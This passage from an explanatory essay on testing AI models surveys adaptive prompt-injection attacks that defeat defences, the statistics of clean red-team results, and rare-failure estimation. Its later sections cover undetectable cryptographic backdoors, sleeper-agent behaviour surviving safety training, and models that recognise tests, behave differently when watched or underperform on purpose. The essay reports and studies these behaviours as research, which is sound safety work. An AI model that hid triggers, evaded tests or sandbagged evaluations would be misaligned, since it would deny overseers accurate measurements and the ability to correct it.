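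The reply is right about robustness, which by definition doesn't depend on how much effort an attack takes. An operator may still care about that effort, but measuring it is a separate task. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

The objection also overstates how much the attacks needed. When the rewriting search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. The information available to the search is easier to criticise, because against the filters it received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger who plants text on a web page would normally not get. But detailed information about a defence was not always necessary. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of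 cases without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it. Participants in the competition didn't know that they might be facing a defence.

### Automated attackers since the twelve re-tests

In 2020, Tramèr's group thought that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Nasr's group later automated part of the process, but people still chose the method for each defence and designed the scoring. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, measures how well language models can break published image defences by themselves.

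Attack programs that adjust to each refusal are now fairly common in tests of language-model defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that revises its strategy over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences around a model that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all the secrets, the first two within 10 rounds.

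The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user receives it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the forbidden output is a known secret, because the program can search for it directly. A check for harmful advice would be much harder to write. The attacks may also have missed a way through, and Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encoded answers is a reason to keep looking.

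A test that allows only one attempt can miss nearly everything an adaptive attacker might do. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, as a conventional single-turn test would, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

Researchers disagree about whether combining defences would help. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in 2025, with success rates above 50% for each. It argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, because an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several filters combined, but those filters were mostly of the same type, so it remains an open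 question whether combining different types would work.

Some newer defences leave the model unchanged and control its actions from outside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test these defences against an attacker who knows their policies, using 629 security cases from AgentDojo. It also requires testers to report how many ordinary tasks the system completes and how often it asks the user for approval, because a monitor could otherwise score well by blocking everything or leaving every decision to the user.

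Defences for web agents (models that operate a browser) have been tested less thoroughly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one defence had been trained against adaptive attacks in text only, a second had been tested with a single fixed instruction aimed at its detector, and the developers of a third had not considered attacks designed for it.

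## How much a clean test result proves

A search that finds no failure may have missed one, but a clean result is still some evidence of reliability. The strength of that evidence is easiest to calculate when nobody is attacking the system and every trial is an independent random draw from the inputs the system will receive in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of such inputs. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean result, a tester can ask which failure rates would have made that result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the dividing line is

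$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that a system that fails more than once in 1,000 uses would pass the test less than 5% of the time. If people use the system ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day.

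Ten times as many clean trials lower the limit only tenfold. To show that there are at most 10 failures a day, the tester would need three million clean trials. One failure among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

### Reliability too high to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

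They also rejected an obvious workaround, running two separately written programs so that the system fails only if both do. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, a feasible amount of testing can confirm it. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and checking for independence means watching for joint failures, which takes as long as the test that the second program was meant to avoid. The same problem arises when someone puts several filters around a language model and multiplies their error rates.

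Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester considers all failure rates $\lambda$ equally plausible beforehand, and the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

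A year without failures justifies only 50% confidence that the next year will also be free of failures. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test.

### Clean results as evidence

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed result under one by its probability under the other. A failure-free system is certain to pass all $n$ trials, and a system with failure rate $p$ passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a clean result favours the failure-free system by a factor of $1/(1-p)^n$.

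If a system passes 300 trials without failing, the odds that it never fails, rather than failing 1% of the time, increase by a factor of about 20. The factor is 1.35 if the alternative is a 0.1% failure rate, and 1.003 if the alternative is one failure in 100,000 uses. A tester who initially considered no failures, a 1% failure rate, and one failure in 100,000 uses equally likely would now give the 1% rate a probability of about 2% and the other two about 49% each. The test has almost ruled out frequent failure, but it has provided almost no information about whether failures are rare or absent.

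Kaur applies this reasoning to benchmarks of harmful prompts. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. In the main examples, the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated rate $p$. A clean result on $n$ prompts then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

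With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, this factor is 0.77. After a clean result, a tester who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. The table shows how many clean, independent prompts would reduce the odds further.

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
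| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, a clean result has to divide those odds by at least 100 to justify release.

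Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a system has an elevated rate of harm if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is a judgment, and automated tests can be much larger. But a harm that is ten times rarer still takes ten times as many trials to test for, so a larger test lowers the threshold without removing it.

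### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough to divide the odds by 10 at a harm rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would still have a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on the suite. Zero failures on AdvBench support an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, or one in 174. The largest suite has 2,100 questions, which lowers the limit to 0.14%.

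The suites are weaker at showing that one model is safer than another. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit involved no new tests of models. It rests on the size of each suite and on assumed harm rates, and Kaur acknowledges that published estimates of those rates are sparse. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

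One of Kaur's headline results is that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This needs careful interpretation, because both outcomes are evidence of safety. The comparison is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, which predict about five failures and about three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, while a clean result favours it by about 14 to 1. When harm is rarer, a failure counts against the model. One failure always refutes a claim of robustness in the sense that the model never fails, but both rates compared here allow for some failures.

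The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Developers of benchmarks often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of $m$ and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274. With families of 25, they are worth about 153.

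The prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks are collections of harmful requests and most users don't make any. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur points out that no large public collection of them exists.

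### Attackers do not draw at random

The assumption of random, independent trials fails when an attacker chooses the prompts. If one prompt in a billion makes a model misbehave, 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly produce a clean result, and ordinary users will rarely encounter the problem. But an attacker can use each reply to choose the next prompt, as the rewriting search by Nasr and colleagues did. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also reuse it and share it with others, so failures become frequent and are no longer independent.

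Even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each attempt works with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A run of 3,000 clean trials is only just enough to rule out a success rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kaur extends the analysis to skilled attackers by counting a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the reply to the last. Suppose such a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. To provide the same evidence when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But if the campaign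 breaks 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a campaign a good test.

These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, testers need a model they know to be unsafe, much as Zimmermann and colleagues used planted weaknesses. The measurement will overstate that rate if the model under test behaves better when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

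### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A single reply shows only whether a model failed that time. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it nearly always refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models that looked equally safe on the first measure differed on the second.

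An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and with so many samples even a very accurate judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures in much larger deployments. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

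1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability $q$ of each query.
3. Take the ten highest values and convert each to the score $-\ln(-\ln q)$.
4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such a high value is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

The straight line has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the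 worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment with freely sampled replies also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

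A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is more informative than "no failures found". It is less reliable when the ten highest values are unrepresentative. The group extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. A straight line through ten refused queries would not reveal a backdoor that needs one exact trigger, because one query without the trigger need not be any closer to activating it than another.

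Measuring the elicitation probabilities can require many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the internal values of a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the change. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered copy. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the copy seldom produces some kind of harmful reply that the original produces. The group also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for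 one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered copy, and keep shifting effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to turn harmful.

### Estimating without finding an example

The methods above study the randomness in a model's replies to a given set of queries. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead asked how often a random input would make a model produce a particular output when the model always picks its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They used very small models and target outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They closely approximated the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random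 inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Some of the methods use importance sampling, which means they search for inputs that produce the target output, then correct the estimate for having searched. Another method doesn't need to find such an input. It splits the model's internal values just before the output into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and the search methods were the most accurate.

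Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because it may be possible to estimate the probability of some failures that are impossible to find. Their example is a program that converts its input into a scrambled 256-bit number, called its SHA-256 hash. It isn't feasible to find an input with a particular hash, but the chance that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in $2^{256}$.

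In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu retested these methods on the same small models. For the rarest targets, the search methods often found no example and estimated the probability as exactly zero, which is the mistake of treating a clean result as proof. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros before scoring the methods, but their correction used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The method that combines internal values tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest targets.

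Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A chance of one in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from target to target, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal values didn't match the real one. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the older method that overestimates scored better, so the best choice depends on which mistake is worse. All of these results concern single tokens in models with at most four layers, which is far from estimating how often a large model will help someone build a weapon.

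### When two attack success rates are comparable

Published tests more often report an attack success rate than a failure probability, and readers use these rates to rank models and attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two rates makes sense only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

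The first condition often fails because the tests allow different numbers of attempts. An attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model in its developers' tests, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds computed gibberish to a prompt. But Generation Exploitation picked the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG had only one. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each attempt, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

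Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies from another Llama 2 model to each of 160 unmodified requests, with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reported success rates on this model of 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that several elaborate jailbreaks were no better than repeating the unmodified request.

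Two models with the same attack success rate after one attempt per request can differ greatly after repeated attempts. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of complying each time it receives a harmful request. Both have a success rate of 20% after one attempt per request. After ten attempts, the rate is still 20% for A but 89% for B.

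Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the effect of persistence. They make $n$ attempts at every request and fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the chances of success. If $R_n$ is the share of requests on which at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, then for a larger number $N$

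$$1-R_N \approx (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $a$ is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break about 84%. In the group's tests, predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were wrong by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the prompt did worse than a competitor on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from refusals.

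The number and skill of the testers matter for the same reason. In the competition run by Nasr's group, the participants together did better than the best individual who tried every scenario. Reporting only the pooled figure can make a model look weaker than one tested by a single team.

The second condition fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different models. If a judge correctly flags a share $T$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $F$ of harmless ones, and the true success rate is $s$, the measured rate is on average

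$$T s + F(1-s)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. But it measures 60% for the first model, where most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms, and 46% for the second, where most are missed harms. This is a realistic concern, as the paper cites a report that two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing as compliance.

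The test requests can also be flawed. The 160 in the jailbreak study were supposed to violate developers' usage policies, but one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation. A model that answers such requests will have a high attack success rate even though there is nothing wrong with answering them.

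### Single prompts and conversations

A 2026 study by Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. According to SC Media, Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

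Conversations averaged about five prompts, so each gave the attacker more chances than a single prompt would. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed if each had the success rate of a single prompt.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
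| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

This comparison is crude, because some requests are harder than others and prompts in a conversation are not independent. But for Grok and Claude, the number of attempts could account for the whole increase. For GPT-5.4, conversations succeeded nearly twice as often as five separate attempts would, which suggests that building on earlier replies helped. Attacks on Nova Micro, an Amazon model, succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. Extra chances can't lower a success rate, so the attacks in the two tests must have differed in some other way, and the gap between the two columns doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

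Cisco concludes that single-prompt tests don't predict real attacks well, and that customers need safeguards outside the model. It has a commercial interest in the second conclusion, but the first is consistent with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose attackers almost never succeeded on the first turn. Small differences between models are less certain. With fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, the difference between 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. The reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro is much too large to be chance.

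## Failures that testing may be unable to find

Testers can find failures that a short test misses by making more attempts and holding longer conversations, but some failures may go undetected under any realistic amount of testing. A dishonest developer can plant a failure that only a secret trigger activates. Training on known failures can remove a behaviour on the inputs that testers tried but leave it on others. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

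### A lock made from a digital signature

The bank's backdoored loan model comes from a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Its trigger is a digital signature. Only the company can make signatures, using its secret key, but anyone can check them with the matching public key. Each signature is valid for only one message.

The company builds the lock as follows:

1. It divides each loan application into a message $m$, which holds everything important, and the least significant digits $z$, which hardly matter.
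2. It adds a checker to the model that uses the public key to test whether $z$ is a valid signature of $m$.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its normal answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and gives the answer the company wants.

To get an application approved, the company signs $m$ with the secret key and writes the signature in place of $z$.

Suppose a signature has 256 binary digits and each message has only one valid signature. A random application then has a valid signature with a probability of 1 in $2^{256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, so in practice random testing will never find one. An adaptive search does no better. The searches that defeated many published defences used near misses to guide the next attempt, but this check gives the same result whether a signature has one wrong digit or 200. Seeing genuine signed applications doesn't help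 either, because a signature for one message doesn't work for any other.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example. Nobody has proved that any function has this property, but most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that some do. If the assumption holds, then for any training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce backdoored models that no efficient test of their outputs can distinguish from models trained honestly.

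The result also limits what tests of robustness can show. Even if a training method always produced models without adversarial examples, any efficient test of outputs that approved those models would approve locked versions of them almost as often. Such a test therefore can't confirm that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust, even when it is.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the lock for image classifiers, although the checking added considerable computation.

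### When an auditor can read the parameters

An auditor who has a model's parameters can inspect its internals as well as run any test of its outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this makes a backdoor harder to hide. Even with the parameters, the auditor can't find an input with the valid signature needed to trigger the backdoor. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the signature checker stays hidden, so an auditor might recognise it.

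The 2022 paper hides a backdoor from such an auditor only in networks with a single hidden layer. In its main example, the network computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The company is supposed to choose the weights $g_i$ at random, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. A dishonest company instead picks a secret vector $s$ and chooses $g_i$ that look random but make every product $g_i\cdot s$ close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's decision. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers.

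This version has weaknesses that the signature lock lacks. The same vector works for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy the vector. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the secret provides. If so, the honestly trained network must have such examples too, or searching for them would distinguish it from the backdoored one. In that case, the construction doesn't show that a robust network can be indistinguishable from one that isn't.

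Bogdanov's group extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet certain conditions, mainly that the first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. The trainer gets a secret vector that this layer maps almost to zero. Adding it to an input changes the input substantially but hardly changes the output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. A system that compares pictures by these outputs could mistake one picture for another.

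Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could not reliably tell these backdoored networks from networks without backdoors. For example, if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the auditor would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The theory is less complete for large language models. One backdoor construction works for any network, including language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions another, built for language models, in which an auditor who has the model's parameters cannot feasibly trigger the backdoor but might be able to detect it.

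### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their method builds on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

Consider a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last three digits of the result, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 300 + 500, a user picks a random number, say 17, asks the program for 300 + 17 and 500 − 17, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers, the most common result is right about 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

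The 2024 paper applies the same idea to models when the correct answers follow a regular pattern. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To evaluate a suspicious input, the buyer picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers back to the suspicious input. The points are chosen so that each one, taken alone, is an ordinary random input. A model with good average accuracy answers nearly all such inputs well, so the backdoor has almost no influence. The buyer repeats the procedure and takes the median to remove the effect of an occasional bad answer. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but the procedure magnifies small errors in the model's answers roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

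A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. It relies on the model being right about most of those copies. A dishonest trainer can make this untrue for selected inputs without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

The guarantee in the 2024 paper holds for any model with good average accuracy, which the buyer can measure, but only if the task has a known structure. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, low-degree polynomials, or certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. A buyer could often learn functions like these without the supplier, although the method can save data or computation. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has a suitable structure, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

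Lange and colleagues describe a newer approach, testable sanitization, that makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The procedure takes a classifier that supposedly has few inputs near its boundary, and either rejects it or returns a similar classifier that does have few inputs there. The corrected classifier resists only changes that are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, that factor is about 32.

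### Whether ordinary training produces such triggers

If an honestly trained model had a failure that no efficient search could find, attackers couldn't find it either, because nobody would have a secret key that reveals it. The networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues show that such failures can exist. Even when honestly trained, these networks contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody has a feasible way to find them. Such a pair would do harm only if somebody came across it by chance.

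An accidental trigger is more dangerous if testers don't think of it but it occurs in ordinary use, as a future date eventually will. Models do learn simpler accidental triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. The programme found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers can potentially exploit these just like planted triggers.

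Researchers found these shortcuts, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce anything like a signature lock, since training keeps what improves performance on its examples, and a checker that never activates on those examples can't improve performance on them. The cryptographic results are therefore mainly a reason to care about who trained a model.

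### Training on the failures that testers found

Developers usually respond to a failure by training the model not to repeat it. If they train it on a set of prompts that produced a forbidden behaviour, the model may stop the behaviour altogether, or it may stop only on prompts similar to those in the set. Both outcomes give the same answers on the training prompts, so the training does not directly favour the first. Testing again with similar prompts would find no failures in either case.

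*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, but the planted behaviour could survive all of it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they appeared safe in tests but still had the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

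Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but no amount of further training by gradient descent changes it. The rewritten network needs one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. This is an extreme theoretical case, since such a network has to be built deliberately and a buyer who tried to retrain it would probably notice that nothing happened.

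The IARPA programme also tried to remove the backdoors it found. Reese and colleagues report that these attempts can reduce the threat but that defenders can't be certain the model is free of backdoors. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains unsolved.

Failures that nobody planted can persist in a similar way. KataGo learned to resist the original ring attack but lost to new variations of it, and a language model trained to resist gibberish attacks gained less protection against reworded requests than against gibberish. Retesting after such training is therefore much more informative if the attacks differ from those used in training.

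### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to consider the question without being asked and to act on the answer. A model can have the ability without it affecting the model's behaviour, in which case test results are still valid.

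Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the requests it classifies as real use and to none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 80% of test prompts and 20% of real prompts as tests. Its failure rate is then 0.2% in testing and 0.8% in use. A million more test prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2%. The rule of three fails here because it requires trials that represent real use, and this test overrepresents prompts that the model classifies as tests. A model can also do worse in testing than in use. It may behave worse because it classifies a situation as a simulation without consequences, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

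Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognize tests by showing it transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asking which is which. They report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The first systematic measurement, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent.

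*EvalDetectBench* collected 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and used up to five questions per model, chosen because they worked best for that model. The 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. If the ratings in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can correctly sort about 81% of each kind of transcript, which is close to the example above.

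These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly, though a model could also conceal that it had detected one. Differences in which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, so the benchmark partly measures writing style.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker ability to recognise evaluations in 37 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Much of this ability came from recognising the format of benchmark questions. On prompts whose format no longer indicated their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

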